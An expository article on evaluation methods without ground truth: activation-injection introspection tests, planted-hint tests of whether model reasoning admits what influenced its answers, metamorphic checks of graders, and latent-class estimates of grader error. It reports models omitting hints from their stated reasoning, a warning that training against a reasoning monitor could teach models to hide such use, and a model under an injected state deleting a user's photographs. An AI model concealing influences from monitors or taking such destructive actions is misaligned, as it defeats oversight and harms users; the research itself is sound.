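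### Detecting a change without reading the state

A model could detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect many injections, but few people would call it introspection.

To test for this, they added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody directly altered its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model might correctly detect the change but misidentify its source. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open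 models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask the model to locate an injected concept rather than identify it. Their prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". The researchers have a record of the correct answer, so they can score the response without a grader.

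Three open models named the right position in 44–66% of injected trials on average, against 10% for guessing, and random directions gave results below 10%. But the models also raised false alarms. On average they correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of clean trials, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these rates would probably be lower for randomly chosen concepts.

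### An injected pain state that models did not report

Other tests have found almost no sign that models can detect changes to their own computation. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation. Their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara applied the method to a direction that other researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. He injected it into two small open models and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, while they did ordinary tasks, then asked them what had changed. The injection also altered the wording of the models' answers, so a model might infer the emotion from its own text. To check for this, he ran a text-only control in which the model read the same altered answer with no injection.

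The small models almost never named an injected emotion unless they also named it from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. In a further test, Ferrara kept the injection active during the question and the answer. At roughly the strength the original researchers had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

At a higher injection strength, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. Under the same injection, it named pain in 38.3% of trials when Ferrara asked it to judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The injection was affecting everything the model wrote about emotion, whether or not the question was about itself. In 6 of 20 comparisons, sadness and fear did have some effect that this control couldn't explain.

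The injected state was certainly present, since a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the report begins. The state also affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and 16–29% with the sadness direction. An evaluator who relied on the model's own reports would have missed a state with serious effects.

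Ferrara trained the two small models on examples with known answers, and they then named the injected state on every new task. This shows that the test can detect a correct report. But the trained models named almost none of the directions left out of their training, so they had learned to recognise particular states, not to report on their activations in general.

Zou and Ferrara both ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and got very different results. They used different concepts, strengths and questions, so a result from one set of experiments is a poor guide to the other.

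If a model names injected concepts more often than any of the controls can explain, the injected state influences the report. This doesn't show that the model can report states that arise without an injection, which may be weaker or take a different form. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the two abilities are connected. After training, the components of a model that detect anomalies also helped it report its own signals. This evidence is limited to simple signals in a model trained for the task.

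These experiments also don't show whether a model experiences anything. The pain direction comes from the difference between texts about pain and other texts, and adding it to a network doesn't show that the network feels pain. Lindsey makes no claim about experience either, and points out that even in a successful trial, the model may invent its description of how the thought feels.

### Planting a hint in the question

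Evaluators can also plant a cause in plain text and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
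4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step mostly substitutes for an independent reference, because a change to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer. But some models also change their answers at random, which an evaluator can measure by asking the question twice without the hint. If 2% of answers move to the chosen wrong option without a hint and 30% do with one, about 1 in 15 of the apparently influenced answers is probably a coincidence.

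Young found 10,276 answers influenced by a hint. The share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also depended on the hint and on the method used to judge the reasoning. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's judgments with those of a two-stage method that searches for keywords and sends unclear cases to three other models.

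| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model may mention a planted hint, such as the professor's opinion, with or without relying on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between grading methods to this difference. On the same answers, the overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% using keywords alone, 82.6% using the two-stage method, and 69.7% using Claude Sonnet 4. Young compared these methods only with one another, not with human labels, so it is unknown which is most accurate. Planting a hint makes it possible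 to establish what influenced the answer, but a grader is still needed to judge whether the model's stated reasoning includes that influence, and the grader needs its own validation.

The wording of the hints matters too. Young took his six types of hint from an earlier study by Chen and others, which found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. Young's figure is 74.8%, and he suggests that the difference is partly due to his more explicit hints. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so readers who see only the final answer learn much less.

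Some newer tests use hints that take work to decode, such as a multiplication whose result identifies the option. A model may need to write out the working, which makes its use of the hint visible. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested several such hints on eleven models and found that the models tended to write out their use of the hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The paper warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

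A planted hint tests only whether a model's explanations mention an influence that the evaluator already knows about. The explanations may mention every planted hint and still leave out an influence that nobody thought to plant.

### Testing relations between outputs

Even when an evaluator doesn't know the right verdict, she may know how two verdicts should relate. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and use it when they have no oracle. For a grader, useful relations include:

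| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | The verdict stays the same |
| Add a factual error to the answer | The score doesn't rise |
| Swap the order of two answers in a comparison | The same answer wins |

The evaluator makes the altered versions, has someone check a sample to confirm that the alterations worked as intended, and has the grader score the original and altered versions separately. She also has it score some unaltered answers twice, because a grader that gives varying verdicts on identical text will break the expected relation between verdicts by chance. If 5% of verdicts change on identical text and 12% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 7 percentage points.

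If a grader passes an answer but fails a faithful paraphrase of it, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If this happens for 12 of 100 answers, at least 12 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the grader's error rate is at least 6%. The verdicts in the other 88 pairs agree, but they could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

A grader that is consistently wrong therefore passes. One that approves every answer gives the same verdict on every paraphrase and never scores a worse answer higher. Requiring the worse answer to score lower would catch that grader, but not one that has a fact wrong. For example, a grader that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will fail "Canberra" however it is phrased, and will also fail the altered answer "Melbourne", so nothing looks wrong. An evaluator would notice the error only by happening to replace "Canberra"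 with "Sydney", which would raise the score.

The grader in the airline and shop study rarely changed its verdicts between runs, but many of them were wrong. Testing the model itself for consistency has the same limitation. An evaluator can ask a question on behalf of users with different political views and check that the facts in the answer don't change, but a model that tells every user the same falsehood will pass.

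The assumed relation between an answer and its altered version can also be false. A reworded answer may have lost a qualification, and an edit meant to damage an answer may leave it intact. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts from medical notes, 44% of the attempts failed verification. Without that check, an evaluator would have blamed the grader for some of those failed edits.

### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

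If several graders score the same answers, their pattern of agreement contains some information about who is right. Evaluators can try to extract it with a latent class model, which assumes that each answer belongs to one of two hidden classes, wrong or right, and that each grader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. They then fit the model by finding the values that best explain the verdicts.

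Whether this can work depends first on having enough data for the number of unknowns. Three graders have three sensitivities and three specificities, and the share of wrong answers, *t*, makes seven unknowns. Each answer produces one of eight patterns of verdicts, from "all three flag it" to "all three pass it". The eight frequencies add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. Each gives an equation like this one:

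share flagged by all three = *t* × *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃)

Here *s* is a grader's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. Seven equations are just enough for seven unknowns.

| Graders | Sets of answers | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The last row is a design that Hui and Walter published in 1980 for diagnostic tests. Two graders are enough if they score two sets of answers with different shares of wrong answers and each grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Those rates often differ between sets, as Fiedler's comparison of two models' answers showed.

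In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate the correct labels and the graders' error rates together. It starts with a provisional label for each answer, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates against those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the graders that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

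The equations have a second solution in which every label is reversed and each grader is wrong where it was right before. The data can't rule this out, so the evaluator has to assume that most of the graders do better than chance.

### When two graders share their errors

Multiplying the graders' rates in the equation assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. For example, a grader must be no more likely to accept a wrong answer that another grader accepted than any other wrong answer. If two graders share errors, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

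Suppose three graders score 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Graders A and B each catch 60% of the wrong answers and pass 95% of the right ones, and they give the same verdict on every answer, perhaps because one company trained both from the same data. Grader C is better. It catches 80% of the wrong answers, passes 95% of the right ones, and errs independently of the others. The evaluator sees only these counts:

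| | C flags | C passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flag | 98 | 62 | 160 |
| A and B pass | 102 | 738 | 840 |

Apart from its mirror image, only one solution fits these counts exactly:

| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 20% | 16% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity of A and B | 95% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of C | 80% | 61% |
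| Specificity of C | 95% | 88% |

The fitted model rates A and B as perfect and C, the best of the three, as the worst. It fits the data exactly, so the evaluator has no sign of the error. A larger sample would only make the wrong figures more precise. With four or more graders, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal some kinds of dependence. But an error shared by the whole panel would still be mistaken for the truth. For example, if every grader passes polite conversations, the two hidden classes may be polite and impolite.

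Real graders usually share some but not all of their errors. The three leading models, for example, were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. A small number of labels can reveal shared errors. Given 50 answers known to be wrong, A would miss about 20. If B's errors were independent of A's, B would miss about 8 of those 20, but in this example it misses all of them.

### What a few labelled datasets add

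Jain and colleagues measured how well agreement among graders identifies invalid feedback on student programs. All 14 graders missed the same 26% of invalid feedback, or about 29% by another count in the paper. If their errors were independent, the graders would have to miss at least 91% of the invalid feedback on average to produce this overlap, but the best grader missed less than half. No voting system can catch an error that every grader misses. Rejecting feedback whenever any grader flags it would catch about 74% of the invalid feedback, but could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback.

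The researchers tried several ways to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid. They compared the estimates with human labels for six models and recorded the largest error, in percentage points.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Reject feedback that at least 4 of the 14 graders reject | 2.8 |
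| Regression with no labelled datasets | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled datasets | 1.2 |

The four-vote rule depends on human labels, because the researchers used them to choose the threshold. The regression estimates each model's share of valid feedback and each grader's two error rates. It fits 42 unknowns to 196 observed pass rates from 14 graders and 14 models, which looks like more than enough data.

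It does badly without labels because those pass rates can't fix the scale. In the notation of the Rogan-Gladen correction, with *J* equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

pass rate = share of valid feedback that the grader accepts − (share of feedback that is invalid × *J*)

If every model produced half as much invalid feedback and every grader had twice the *J*, all the pass rates would stay the same. For example, a grader that accepts 95% of valid feedback will pass 90.5% of a model's feedback if 10% of it is invalid and *J* is 0.45, or if 5% is invalid and *J* is 0.9. Adding more graders doesn't help, because doubling every grader's *J* would still offset halving the invalid feedback. Human labels for even one model are enough to set the scale. With one labelled dataset, the regression matched the four-vote rule.

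With five labelled datasets, the regression's error was 1.2, less than half the four-vote rule's 2.8. Part of this improvement may come from how the researchers calculated the two figures. Each test used five of the six datasets for calibration and left only one for measuring error, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that can be badly wrong.

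The labelled sets were also fairly large, with between about 870 and 1,230 pieces of feedback each. Jain and colleagues suggest that labelling only the feedback on which the graders disagree might take less work. But this would leave out the errors that all 14 graders missed, so some of the labels should go to feedback that every grader accepted.
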